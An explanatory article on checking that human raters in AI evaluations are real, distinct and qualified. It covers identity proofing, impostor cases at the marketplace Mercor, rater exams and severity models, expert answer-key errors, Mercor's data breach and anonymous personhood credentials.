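Software identifies a device by its fingerprint, a combination of hardware and software characteristics that another device is unlikely to share. To verify a bank account, the checker can deposit a few cents and ask the applicant for the exact amount, which proves that the applicant has access to the account but not that they are its only user. Each signal alone is weak evidence that two raters are the same person, but a shared device, a shared bank account and similar faces are much stronger evidence together.

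Cheats know about these checks. ITPro reports that, in the same research, Recorded Future found one person managing at least four identities at once and groups using tools designed for running several accounts.

### False matches in a large pool

Face searches have a further difficulty that comes from the size of the pool. Suppose that the software mistakes two different people for one another once in a million comparisons, and that a marketplace already has 50,000 raters. The chance that a new and honest applicant matches at least one of them is:

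1 − (1 − 0.000001)^50,000 ≈ 0.049

Although each comparison is extremely reliable, the applicant has about a 4.9% chance of a false hit. This assumes that errors are independent, which isn't quite true, because an applicant whose sister is in the pool faces a higher risk.

As with the stricter check on rater panels, false alarms can outnumber real duplicates when duplicates are rare. Suppose that ten of every 1,000 applicants already have an account, and that the search catches nine of them but also wrongly flags about 48 of the 990 honest applicants. Only nine of the 57 flagged applicants, or 16%, are real duplicates, so a marketplace that rejected everyone flagged would turn away about five honest applicants for each duplicate.

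NIST forbids checkers to refuse anyone because of such a search until a person has reviewed the match. It also requires that at most one search in 1,000 produce a false match, however many comparisons each search involves. At that rate, the 1,000 applicants would produce nine real hits and about one false one. Meeting that limit in a pool of 50,000 requires software that errs no more than about once in 50 million comparisons. Software that only just met NIST's limit for matching a face to a document, one error in 10,000, would produce a false hit for more than 99% of honest applicants in that pool. A marketplace that advertises its face-matching accuracy should therefore state whether the figure is for searching a pool or for matching a face to a document.

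Someone who runs an evaluation can avoid most of this difficulty by comparing only its own raters with each other. The three cardiologists form three pairs of faces, so at an error rate of one in a million, the chance of a false match is three in a million. The 149 physicians in Feng and colleagues' study form 11,026 pairs, which gives a chance of about 1.1%. Readers of one evaluation need to know only that nobody filled two of its slots. Searching the whole pool is still useful to a marketplace, for example to stop someone it has banned from enrolling again.

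### How impostors got through enrolment

The reported case closest to AI evaluation is that of Mercor, a marketplace that has recruited 50,000 lawyers, scientists, programmers and other specialists to produce training data for AI developers. In April 2026, Forbes' *Mercor's 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* reported that Mercor employees suspected that North Korean operatives were working for the company and using stolen credentials to get around its identity checks. Former employees said the problem had begun by November 2024.

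According to *S 22 godine osnovali startup i postali milijarderi*, in Forbes' Croatian edition, staff called the suspects "NK" and considered them among the best programmers on the platform. One of the first suspects was a trusted project lead, whom Mercor dismissed after fraud-detection systems confirmed the suspicion. A former employee reviewing video interviews saw several people behind one applicant, all wearing the same headsets, in what looked like a shared office rather than the expected home office. Another applicant's video showed the same scene from a different angle.

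Mercor then tested several identity-checking systems and set up an anti-fraud team. It now uses Persona, an identity-verification company, and claims that its detection systems lead the industry.

Forbes attributes the North Korean connection to former employees, not to a court or a public investigation, so it remains an allegation. The story also concerns training data, so it is not evidence that impostors scored any published evaluation. If the suspects were as skilled as their colleagues thought, the false names may have done little harm to the data. False names would matter more in an evaluation, where two people who share an office could fill slots A and B and agree on their scores while the developer believed that they lived in different cities and had never met.

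Expert networks, which arrange paid conversations between investors and specialists, face similar problems. In *Demand for AI experts brings deepfakes and chatbot impostors*, an October article for the news site Semafor, Hoffman (2026) reports that investors' demand for anyone who understands AI has attracted impostors. The networks are responding with more screening, identity checks and questions intended to expose AI-generated avatars. This account comes from the industry itself and concerns advisers to investors rather than raters, but a person who can pose as an AI specialist for an investor could presumably try the same with an evaluation.

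Waugh (2026) reported in *Journalist response platform plays 'whack-a-mole' against AI deluge of PR content* that Qwoted, a service that connects journalists with experts, had banned hundreds of public relations agencies, executives and supposed experts. Some apparently did not exist, and others were using AI to write their answers or commenting outside their field. Identity proofing should catch the invented experts, but it would pass a real person who claims expertise they lack.

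*Insights into Suspected DPRK Workers*, by the security company Huntress, gives a clear example of forged documents that used a real person's data. It describes an August 2026 investigation at a financial services company, where a sales and marketing employee had started 13 days earlier. Investigators recovered identity documents from the employee's computer. The identification numbers were all valid, and the full name, date of birth and location matched those of someone whose arrest photograph the police had published. But the face on the documents was different, and the signature appeared to have been added digitally.

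Huntress concluded that someone had replaced a real person's face with another, probably the employee's. The mismatch between the two photographs is strong evidence of forgery. The evidence of a North Korean connection is weaker, because Huntress inferred it from equipment and habits that resembled those in earlier cases. Comparing the portrait on the document with the issuer's own photograph probably would have exposed the forgery, but checking the numbers against official records or comparing the portrait with the employee would not have.

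An earlier Huntress case shows the value of comparing applicants' documents with one another. In February 2026, an Australian health-care organisation suspected that three employees were North Koreans posing as Chinese workers. Two of them had provided passports, identity cards and electricity bills that looked legitimate at first glance. But the passports had issue dates one day apart, and the photos of them were taken eight minutes apart with the same model of phone. The two employees supposedly lived on the same street, and both appeared to have submitted a photo of the back of the same damaged identity card. Their electricity bills misspelled the same English words and contained links to an electricity company in Arizona.

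Huntress believes that one person made both sets. It also found that one employee shared a name with a real health-care worker, whose online pictures looked nothing like the person on the documents. Someone who searched only for the name would have found a real career in health care.

Attempts like these often succeed when the impostor can keep trying. Biometric Update's *Github reveals how North Korean hackers create synthetic identities to infiltrate businesses* reports on a group that created at least 135 false identities, with generated faces and forged passports. By the group's own records, just over 40% of its attempts to pass identity checks succeeded. Those checks were run by e-mail and networking sites, which may be less strict than a good marketplace. If each attempt has an independent 40% chance of success, a group needs seven or eight attempts on average to fill three rater slots.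 If the chance is 10%, which is NIST's limit for forged documents, the group needs about 30 attempts, and the marketplace has many more opportunities to notice that something is wrong.

It is uncertain how often marketplaces should expect such attempts. Gerut (2026), in *Half of remote IT job applications now carry North Korean fraud patterns*, reports that Endorsed, a start-up that sells applicant screening, flagged 11% of applications for US remote IT jobs in the third quarter of 2024, 44% a year later and 47% in the most recent quarter. The flagged applications showed suspicious patterns but were not confirmed to come from impostors, and Endorsed profits from concern about impostors. Even if the true share is far lower, assuming that nearly all applicants are honest looks risky for well-paid remote work that anyone can apply for.

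### What a passed check supports

Suppose an outside firm compares each cardiology rater's face with the passport office's photograph, confirms the rater's specialist certification, has each hospital pass a code on to its cardiologist, and compares the three faces with one another. If the firm reports what it did and when, readers have good reason to believe that three different cardiologists enrolled on that date. The firm can answer yes or no for each claim, so readers needn't see anyone's passport and fewer organisations hold sensitive records, which is a worthwhile precaution after the Mercor data breach. The head of marketing who wanted to fill all three slots under invented names would need three faces and three sets of documents that pass, as well as access to three cardiologists' messages.

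Identity and licence checks provide little evidence about conflicts of interest. Some other outside records can help, such as the US federal Open Payments database, which lists many payments from drug and device makers to doctors. But a company that sells only a chatbot may not have to report its payments there, and public filings usually name only large shareholders. A cardiologist who owns a few thousand dollars' worth of the company's shares could pass every identity and licence check.

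Checking raters against outside records also does not reveal collusion, including collusion with the organisation that does the checking. According to several former Mercor employees quoted by Forbes, a manager on one of the company's largest accounts recruited his father and brother as "experts" and sent them hundreds of thousands of dollars in bonuses. Mercor's spokesperson told Forbes that the company had recovered the money and that no customer had lost any. Relatives with genuine passports would pass identity proofing at any level, and if the manager also decided who counted as an expert, the company might never have checked them against a register. NIST requires checkers to have controls against dishonest staff for this reason.

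An impostor may not need a forged document if somebody will lend a real identity. Fortune reports that North Korean workers sometimes buy identities from Americans. The seller can pass level 3 by attending the check in person with their own passport. If the seller then hands over the login, or a busy cardiologist gives hers to an assistant, the enrolment record is still accurate, but somebody else scores the 200 answers.

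## The view that the ratings themselves show who is qualified

If being qualified means rating well, even a skilled impostor like those suspected at Mercor may be qualified. On this view, a cardiologist's diploma is only indirect evidence that she can rate a chatbot's answers about heart disease. Cardiologists tend to judge such answers better than other people do, but testing how well someone rates them is more direct. A nurse who spots dangerous advice as reliably as a cardiologist does is just as qualified to rate the answers. A cardiologist who only skims them is not qualified, even if her documents are genuine.

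A medical licence also doesn't show that a doctor can apply a company's scoring guide, which is part of the skill of rating. A doctor who knows a great deal about heart failure may not know whether the guide treats a missing warning as a minor flaw or as a reason to reject the answer.

### How to test a rater

Many projects begin with an entry exam. Applicants read the scoring guide, score some sample outputs, and can start work if enough of their scores match the organisers' answer key. Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues (2025), in *Eye of Judgement*, selected, trained and examined the experts who scored POLLUX, a test of how well language models write in Russian. The experts had to give a written reason for every score, and the researchers discarded scores whose reasons did not follow the required format. A correct score can come from a lucky guess or a mistaken argument. Somebody has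 to read the reasons to find out, which would take a long time for POLLUX's 467,751 scores.

An exam has to be long enough to separate good raters from lucky ones, for example when applicants mark answers acceptable or unacceptable and must get 80% right to pass.

| How often the applicant is right | Chance of passing with 20 items | Chance of passing with 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.6% | Almost zero |
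| 70% | 24% | About 2% |
| 90% | 96% | Over 99% |

People who guess fail the short exam, but about a quarter of those who are right only 70% of the time pass it, and 56% pass if they can retake it twice with new items. A marketplace that advertises its pass mark should also state how many items the exam has and how many attempts it allows.

Organisations that mark educational tests check their raters more often. ETS, a US testing organisation, requires its raters to complete training and supervised practice, then pass a certification test every time they score, according to its *Fair, unbiased and accurate scoring*. A rater who passed in March may by June have forgotten the guide or gradually become more lenient without noticing. Supervisors also reread a random selection of responses and correct any errors. One rater scores each response, and at least one more scores it independently if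 the candidate's total is close to the pass mark. AI evaluations with a pass mark could copy this rule, which adds ratings where they are most likely to change a decision.

Raters may also work less carefully once they have passed. Organisers can check for this by mixing gold items, whose correct ratings are already known, into the ordinary work. The attention checks in Hosking and Lapata's paraphrase experiment were a simple version, but they showed only that a worker was reading. A good gold item for cardiology raters might contain an error that only someone who knew the subject would catch.

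A few gold items provide little information about any one rater. If the 200 answers in slot B include ten gold items and the rater gets nine right, her true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. If they include 100 gold items and she gets 90 right, the range narrows to 82% to 95%, but she then spends half her time on answers the company didn't need her to rate.

Organisers can check a rater's consistency without an answer key by showing her the same item twice, preferably some weeks apart, and seeing whether she gives it the same score. Experts often fail this test on difficult material. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) summarises research in which pathologists who looked again at the same breast biopsies with atypical cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. A rater who contradicts herself that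 often can't be a reliable guide to such cases. But a rater can also be consistent and still unreliable, for example if she always rejects answers that mention aspirin.

### Separating a harsh rater from a bad answer

Two competent raters may apply the same guide with different severity. This can distort a comparison between AI systems if one system's outputs go mainly to the harsher rater. Statisticians who work on exams have a standard way to correct for this, the many-facet Rasch model. In its simplest form, for verdicts of acceptable or unacceptable, it is:

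log(p / (1 − p)) = quality of the answer − severity of the rater

Here p is the chance that this rater will accept this answer. The left-hand side is the log-odds, which is zero when p is 50% and rises with p.

Suppose that the cardiology company compares two chatbots, X and Y. Rater A scores X's answers and accepts 85% of them, while rater C scores Y's and accepts 60%, so X appears to be much better. But A and C have also both scored the same 100 additional answers, of which A accepted 90 and C only 50. For simplicity, assume that the answers within each set are equally good. On the shared set, A's log-odds are log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, and C's are log(0.5/0.5), or 0. The answers were identical, so the gap of 2.2 must come from the raters. If we set their average severity at zero, A's severity is −1.1 and C's is 1.1. Adding each rater's severity to their log-odds gives the quality of the chatbots:

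| Chatbot | Rater | Answers accepted | Log-odds | Severity | Estimated quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | 85% | 1.7 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Y | C | 60% | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

Chatbot Y is better after all. A rater of average severity would accept about 82% of its answers and 65% of X's. This calculation needs the 100 shared answers, because without them nobody could tell whether C was harsh or Y was bad. If every rater scores every output, severity affects both chatbots in much the same way, so their ranking is more reliable. But a claim such as "85% of answers were acceptable" would still depend on which raters judged them.

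Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied a fuller version of the model to data OpenAI had published. This version allows for criteria that are harder to satisfy than others, and for raters who avoid the ends of a scale. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of 639 news articles on accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality, using a scale from 1 to 7. The summaries came from 19 sources, including language models, human writers and a rule that copied the article's first three sentences.

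Most of the raters were roughly average in severity, but three were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale. On the raw averages, T5 scored highest of the language models, and the best model trained on human feedback came third. Severe raters had scored the third-place model's summaries. After the correction, it and another model trained on human feedback scored higher than all the other models and the human writers.

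This is a large change, but it is uncertain how much of it is real. Many summaries had only one rater. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted the model to each source separately, because they could not estimate a version that included the source as a factor. The separate fits may not share a scale, in which case the sources' estimated qualities are not strictly comparable. They call the results a proof of concept. They also point out that rater severity matters more in AI projects that hire a few people for a short time than in educational testing, where companies use large pools of experienced raters.

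A severity model measures raters only against one another, so it can wrongly adjust the ratings of the one who is right. If the raters in slots A and B miss dangerous doses that the cardiologist in slot C notices, C will look harsh, and the correction will raise the estimated quality of the answers that C rejected. Such a model can make raters comparable, but someone has to establish first that they are competent.

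### Whether credentials predict good ratings

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well models answer health questions, provides the largest set of expert ratings for studying this. Its physicians read a conversation and a model's response, then judged whether the response met a criterion, such as asking for missing information. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. A case is one combination of conversation, response and criterion, and 94% of cases had exactly two raters. The raters disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

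The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in the verdicts came from each source.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Which physician gave the verdict | 2.4% |
| Which criterion the physician applied | 15.8% |
| Everything else, mainly the particular case | 81.8% |

The 2.4% means that few physicians were consistently much more lenient or severe than the rest. Removing the votes of seven physicians whose grading stood out lowered the overall disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. But the 2.4% measures leniency, not skill. Two physicians who each accept 76% of responses add nothing to it, even if one accepts the right 76% and the other chooses at random.

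Even 2.4% can matter in a small panel. It corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points in how often individual physicians accept a response. Two panels of three physicians, drawn at random from this pool and given the same outputs, would typically differ by about 5 points because of leniency alone. That is enough to reverse the ranking of two similar chatbots if a different panel rates each one.

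Borgohain and Mariathas treat all of the 81.8% as noise in the physicians' judgements, which probably overstates the noise, because physicians often agree about which responses are better. Two physicians rating the same case disagreed about 22% of the time, which implies a variance of 0.11 within cases, compared with a total of 0.18. By this rough calculation, more than a quarter of the 81.8% reflects real differences between responses that both physicians recognised. The rest is disagreement about particular cases. Physicians could consistently see such cases differently, or they could change their own minds on another day. No physician rated the same case twice, so the data can't separate these explanations.

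Disagreement about a case is weak evidence that either physician is incompetent. Other physicians had labelled many of the HealthBench conversations by whether they lacked context or were unclear, and whether the medicine was uncertain. Raters disagreed on 28.0% of cases where information was missing or ambiguous and on 13.2% of cases with no such problem. If a patient asks whether to stop taking a blood thinner and doesn't mention an operation next week, one careful cardiologist may assume there is a reason for the question and another may not. Better-qualified raters might still disagree about such cases, but better-written items would remove some of the disagreement. However, the labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

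Disagreement was no higher, at 13.4%, in cases where the medicine itself was uncertain. This may be because physicians can agree that a question has no settled answer and that a good response should admit it. They disagreed most about responses of middling quality, but some of this pattern is automatic because the researchers measured quality with the same verdicts. The 71% agreement among GDPval's graders could likewise reflect closely matched work as much as poor judgement.

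HealthBench can't show whether a medical licence improves ratings, because every rater was a physician. It is also only a weak test of whether having the right specialty improves them. Physicians agreed no more often on cases that appeared to match their specialty, but the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases they had received, and acknowledge that the test could easily have missed a real effect. In *Think Like a Doctor*, most of the cases on which the gastroenterologist gave no preference were outside gastroenterology, which suggests that specialty does affect ratings.

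To learn whether credentials matter, researchers have to compare people who have them with people who don't. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, using 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to be supportive. Three communication specialists answered the same 21 questions as crowd workers, such as how far the supporter had validated the other person's emotions. Each question applied to 50 of the conversations. Agreement between pairs of specialists had a median weighted kappa of 0.58. The median was 0.33 between the specialists' median rating and the crowd's average, according to the paper's individual results, although its discussion section gives 0.20. It was 0.60 between the specialists and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

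At first sight this is good evidence for credentials. Crowd workers also gave higher average scores than the specialists on 18 of the 21 questions. In one dataset, for nearly half of the conversations the specialists found dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought the supporter had validated the other person's emotions or shown understanding. A Rasch model would therefore estimate that a lone specialist on a panel of crowd workers is a severe rater.

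However, the results also give some support to training and testing. Most of the crowd workers had little or no training, but the eight who rated one of the four datasets had up to an hour, with feedback on 100 practice ratings. Kumar and colleagues conclude that these workers fell short of the specialists, but that is clear for only one of their three questions. On the other two, the workers' agreement (kappa) with the specialists' median rating was 0.70 and 0.37, while the middle values for pairs of specialists were 0.53 and 0.29. The comparison slightly favours the workers, because a median of three ratings varies less than a single specialist's rating. It still suggests that a short course can close much of the gap between crowd workers and specialists on some tasks. Gemini had no formal qualification either, though its instructions included examples that specialists had scored.

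The specialists were also three of the paper's authors, and one of them had trained with another. They may have agreed partly because they had learned the same approach, the problem Artstein and Poesio describe with long-standing collaborators. The kappa of 0.58 therefore doesn't isolate the effect of expertise, though this doesn't mean that their ratings were wrong.

In the same study, the people who had asked for support also rated how the replies made them feel, on six questions. The crowd's ratings matched theirs better than the specialists' did, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. Kumar and colleagues warn that the crowd and the people who asked for support may both have been generous, which would produce some agreement. But the crowd may have been the better raters if the evaluation is meant to find out whether people feel understood, while the specialists were better if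 it is meant to apply a theory of good communication. People designing a test of raters must choose one of these standards before the test can identify who is qualified.

### Who supplies the right answers

Every gold item depends on an expert whose answer the organisers trust. If the organisers chose that expert for her diploma, they are still relying on a credential, but it is the expert's instead of the rater's. This can be worthwhile, since a company could pay three excellent cardiologists to decide the answers to 100 gold items and then use those items to test hundreds of applicants. But any mistake in the answer key affects every applicant.

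Experts' answer keys can contain many mistakes. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,500 very difficult questions from specialists around the world to test language models. Graduate-level reviewers gave feedback on each question, and then the organisers and expert reviewers had to approve it. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientific research, later checked the chemistry and biology questions with human reviewers and AI. It concluded that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers or showed them to be misleading, according to *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, an article on the AI news site The Decoder. The exam's expert reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question, and the organisers had not required a full accuracy check. Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind the exam,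 then did its own check and put the error rate at 18%.

The exam's physics questions had similar problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how models reason about physics, examined 99 of them and found 16 whose official answers were incorrect or physically impossible. The selected questions needed several steps of reasoning, so the rate for simpler ones may be lower. Zhai, Wang and colleagues have since produced a revised version of the whole exam in *HLE-Verified* (2026).

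The way the organisers selected questions probably made the errors more common. They rejected any question that leading language models could answer, and a model that gives the right answer to a question with a wrong key appears to have failed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, and models know the true answer to 80% of all the questions. Only 190 of the 950 questions with correct keys would remain, along with nearly all of the 50 with wrong keys. The share of wrong keys would rise from 5% to about 21%. The same can happen when organisers try to make a test demanding by keeping only the gold items that many raters fail.

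If 29% of the keys in the 20-item exam were wrong, a cardiologist who judged every answer correctly would match the key only 71% of the time on average. She would have about a 27% chance of passing, while someone who shared the key-writer's mistakes would pass every time. Most gold items are easier than these questions and should contain fewer errors. But if organisers choose only items with obvious answers, they can't tell how well a rater handles borderline answers, where expertise matters most.

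de Wynter (2026), in *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, proposes a way to test an evaluator without any known answers. For each item, the evaluator has to produce a similar one that should receive the same label. A checker then picks one of two challenges at random. It compares either how the parts of the two items satisfy the scoring criteria or which criteria each item meets overall. Under the method's assumptions, an evaluator that doesn't know the correct labels passes a round with probability 1/4, so it passes three rounds with probability 1/64, or less than 2%. In an experiment with strings of ones and zeros, OpenAI's o3-mini model passed for 81% of items of a kind whose rules it had seen and 28% of items of an unfamiliar kind.

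This method doesn't need an answer key, but it still needs experts to write the criteria. If the cardiology guide has no criterion for drug interactions, a rater who ignores them could pass every round. The method is designed mainly for language models. A human rater would have to invent a similar answer for each round, which could take longer than rating the original.

### What a rater can pass without being independent

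A high score shows that whoever took the test was competent on items like those in the test, but not that two accounts belong to two people. One excellent cardiologist who registers for slots A, B and C would pass all three entry exams and answer nearly all the gold items correctly. The better she is, the harder the deception is to detect, because the organisers would expect three strong raters to agree. Someone who used a language model might also pass, so a high score may not reflect the rater's own skill.

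A high score on the gold items also doesn't show that a rater is impartial. Suppose that 160 of the chatbot's 200 answers are clearly good or clearly bad and the other 40 are borderline. A fair rater would accept half of the 40. A cardiologist with shares in the company could rate the clear answers honestly and accept every borderline one, which would raise the chatbot's score by 20 answers, or 10 percentage points. If the gold items are all clear cases, she would get them all right. If some are borderline, she could defend most of her choices as reasonable differences of opinion. Blinding protects against this better than any competence test, as long as she can't recognise the company's chatbot by its style.

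### A study that could settle the value of credentials

Neither HealthBench nor the empathy study shows whether an evaluator who already uses a good exam should also require a diploma. A better study would recruit licensed cardiologists and people without a medical licence, such as nurses and medical students. All the unlicensed raters would have to pass the exam. A randomly chosen half of the cardiologists would also take it, and any who failed would not go on to rate. Although the organisers can't assign licences at random, they can give each group a random selection of answers from one common pool, so that no group receives easier work.

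Researchers could avoid relying on a disputed answer key by inserting known errors into sound answers, such as a tenfold overdose or a drug that is dangerous in pregnancy. They could then count how many of these errors each group of raters found and how many sound answers it rejected. The raters should not know which answers contain planted errors, and whoever analyses the results should not know which group is which.

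Such a study would be affordable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a group that finds 85% of the errors and one that finds 90%, each group needs about 680 ratings of faulty answers if every rating is independent. But ratings by the same person are not fully independent. If each rater scores 50 faulty answers and individual raters account for 2.4% of the variation, as in HealthBench, each group needs about 1,500 ratings, or 30 raters. Each rater would also score a similar number of sound answers. At three minutes per answer, the work would take each rater about five hours.

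Some of the planted errors should be of types the exam doesn't cover. If the unlicensed raters find as many of these as the cardiologists who passed the exam, requiring a licence adds little for this kind of work, and evaluators can recruit from a much larger pool. If the unlicensed raters do well only on the types of error the exam covers, the licence is evidence of knowledge that the exam doesn't test. That knowledge would be most useful in evaluations of new systems, whose mistakes nobody has yet catalogued.

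## The view that uniqueness can be proved without naming the rater

An evaluator who requires a medical licence has to find out who holds it, so somebody usually keeps a file on each rater. Thieves may copy the file, and a face is much harder to replace than a password. If the company in the cardiology example can also use the file to see that Anna Weber, in slot B, rejected half of its chatbot's answers, it can leave her out of the next evaluation or complain to her hospital. A rater who expects this has a reason to be lenient, which can skew the results.

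On this view, cryptography can prove to the company that different people fill rater slots A, B and C without identifying them, so the company doesn't need their names.

### The Mercor breach

The main recent example of what can go wrong with such files is a theft at Mercor, the rater marketplace that also suspected impostors among its workers. The theft began with LiteLLM, free software that developers use to connect their programs to AI models. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two altered versions of LiteLLM on the public site where programmers download Python software. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, write in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) that the site blocked the altered versions after about 40 minutes. Hackread's *AI Firm Mercor Confirms Breach as Hackers Claim 4TB of Stolen Data* traces the attack to an earlier compromise of Trivy, another software tool, that exposed secret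 access keys.

The altered versions copied passwords and access keys from any system that installed them. Mercor confirmed in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected experts, that an intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data. The intruder reportedly got in with a stolen credential for Tailscale, which companies use to run private networks.

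Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026) links the LiteLLM attack to TeamPCP, a criminal group. Lapsus$, an extortion group, later claimed to have Mercor's data and published samples, but it is unclear how it got the data. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) lists what Lapsus$ claimed to hold. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) and ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data* describe the lawsuits that followed. There were at least seven by late April.

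| | Mercor confirmed | Lapsus$ claimed | Lawsuits allege |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | No figure | About 4 terabytes | No figure |
| People | A "very limited subset" of nearly five million experts | A 211-gigabyte user database | More than 40,000 people, by one estimate |
| Kinds of data | Sensitive personal information | 3 terabytes of video interviews and identity documents, including passports, and 939 gigabytes of source code | Interview recordings, facial biometrics and screenshots of workers' computers |

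Mercor's description and the estimate of 40,000 could both be right, since 40,000 is only 0.8% of five million. It is harder to establish what the thieves took, because the public copy of Mercor's letter has a blank where the stolen data should be listed. Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* reported in the spring that the data appeared to include identity documents and recordings of faces and voices, but Mercor had not confirmed that the leaked material was real. Mercor disputes the lawsuits' claims.

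On 25 June, Mercor (2026) announced that its investigation had found no evidence that anyone had used the data for fraud. It offered identity protection services to those affected and said that all frontier labs had increased their work with it. This is difficult to reconcile with teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*, which reports that Meta ended its work with Mercor after the breach.

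If the thieves did get passports and interviews, later identity checks will be less reliable, because a passport scan and a video of the same person talking are most of what a remote check requires. Ben Colman, who runs the deepfake-detection company Reality Defender, wrote on LinkedIn that the breach would help criminals imitate "countless people". The risk is real, though Colman has a financial interest in such worries.

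IDScan, which checks identity documents, faces claims like those against Mercor. Plaintiffs have filed four lawsuits against it and want each to proceed as a class action. *IDScan Faces Four Lawsuits Over Alleged Data Breach* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs sued after the operators of a dark-web service said they had over 153 million US and Canadian driver's licence records. The lawsuits have not established that the records came from IDScan.

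### How one check produces many pseudonyms

Cryptographers have worked on anonymous credentials since the 1980s. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) builds on that work and on existing "proof-of-personhood" systems to describe how such credentials could separate real people from AI systems and false accounts. It has more than 30 authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities, and some who work for companies that build digital identity systems. The paper is about online services in general, but a panel of raters has the same problem.

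A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person who enrolled with an issuer, such as a government office. Adler and colleagues require that the issuer give each person at most one credential and that the holder appear under a different pseudonym at each service. Nobody should be able to connect the pseudonyms, even if the services and the issuer share their records.

They don't recommend a particular design. In one common design, Weber would enrol in the cardiology evaluation as follows:

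1. The issuer checks Weber's identity once and confirms that she doesn't already have a credential.
2. Her phone creates a long random number, the secret. The issuer signs it without seeing it, and the signed secret is her credential.
3. When she joins the evaluation, her phone combines the secret with the evaluation's name to produce a pseudonym.
4. The phone sends the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is that the pseudonym comes from a secret that the issuer has signed.
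5. The company checks the proof and looks for the pseudonym among those already enrolled.

The third step is a calculation:

pseudonym = f(secret, name of the evaluation)

The function f always gives the same result for the same two inputs, but nobody can work out the secret from the result. If Weber tries to enrol twice in one evaluation, her phone can only produce the same pseudonym again. She gets a different pseudonym in another evaluation because that evaluation has a different name.

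| What happens | Pseudonym | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A cardiologist enrols for slot A | 02fa… | Accepted |
| Weber enrols for slot B | 7c1e… | Accepted |
| Weber applies for slot C with a new e-mail address | 7c1e… | Rejected as a duplicate |
| Another cardiologist enrols for slot C | b94d… | Accepted |
| Weber joins a different company's evaluation | e530… | Accepted, with no visible link to 7c1e… |

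This differs from an ordinary pseudonym, which anyone can invent. It also avoids the false matches that make face searches difficult in a large pool. If the full pseudonyms are 256 bits long, the chance that two of 50,000 raters share one by accident is effectively zero, so twins, or doctors who use the same hospital computer, are not mistaken for one person.

### Adding the medical licence

So far the company knows only that three people have enrolled. To show that they are cardiologists, each needs a second credential from a body that certifies doctors. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, publishes a format for such credentials, the Verifiable Credentials Data Model 2.0, a full standard since May 2025. Dublin Core's *Verifiable Credentials* describes its three roles. In the example, the certifying body is the issuer, which signs the credential.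 The cardiologist is the holder, who stores it, and the company is the verifier, which checks it.

Weber's certificate would contain her name, licence number, specialty and expiry date. With selective disclosure, her phone can reveal the specialty and hide the rest, and the company can still check the issuer's signature.

The company also has to know that the certificate and the personhood credential belong to the same person. Otherwise one cardiologist could lend her certificate to two friends, and all three would pass as cardiologists. The two issuers can prevent this by signing the same secret, so the phone can prove in one step that both credentials contain it.

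A simpler design would have the certifying body also issue the personhood credential, since it already has a reason to keep one record per doctor. A national specialty board would suit this better than state licensing boards, because a US doctor can hold licences in several states and might get a credential from each.

The W3C format alone meets neither of Adler and colleagues' requirements. An issuer can use it to sign ten credentials for one person. Selective disclosure doesn't guarantee unlinkability either, because if Weber shows the same signed certificate to two companies, they can match the signatures. An issuer could instead give her a batch of single-use copies, but then the company needs another way to tell that two copies belong to one person. The per-evaluation pseudonym solves both problems if the software uses zero-knowledge proofs and never shows the signature.

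Small details can also identify a rater. GovStack's *Cross-Cutting Requirements*, a specification for digital wallets, warns that timestamps and version numbers may connect two uses of a credential. It recommends but does not require unlinkability. Raters who must explain their scores may be recognisable from their writing. If the company asks for a specialist in congenital heart defects from a small state, only a few people may qualify, so even a perfect zero-knowledge proof would leave Weber easy to find.

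### How much depends on the issuer

John Douceur showed that separate identities do not prove separate people unless a trusted authority vouches for them. Here the issuer is that authority. If it accepts a forged passport, the forger gets a credential as valid as Weber's, and the company is unlikely to notice because it sees neither a face nor a document. Under an early draft of the standard, W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2023), verifiers use their own rules to assess the issuer, the proof, the subject and the claims before relying on a credential.

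Preventing duplicates is also harder for an issuer than for a single evaluation, because false face matches become more common as the pool grows. Adler and colleagues point out that a credential need not involve biometrics. A state could give one to each holder of a tax number, for example. This approach avoids face searches but depends on the state having given each person only one number.

A dishonest issuer is worse than a careless one because it could create as many credentials as it liked. Since pseudonyms hide who holds each credential, outsiders couldn't tell the fake raters from the real ones. Auditors could compare the number of credentials with the number of people enrolled, but evaluators should still refuse any issuer with a tie to the company whose product is being tested.

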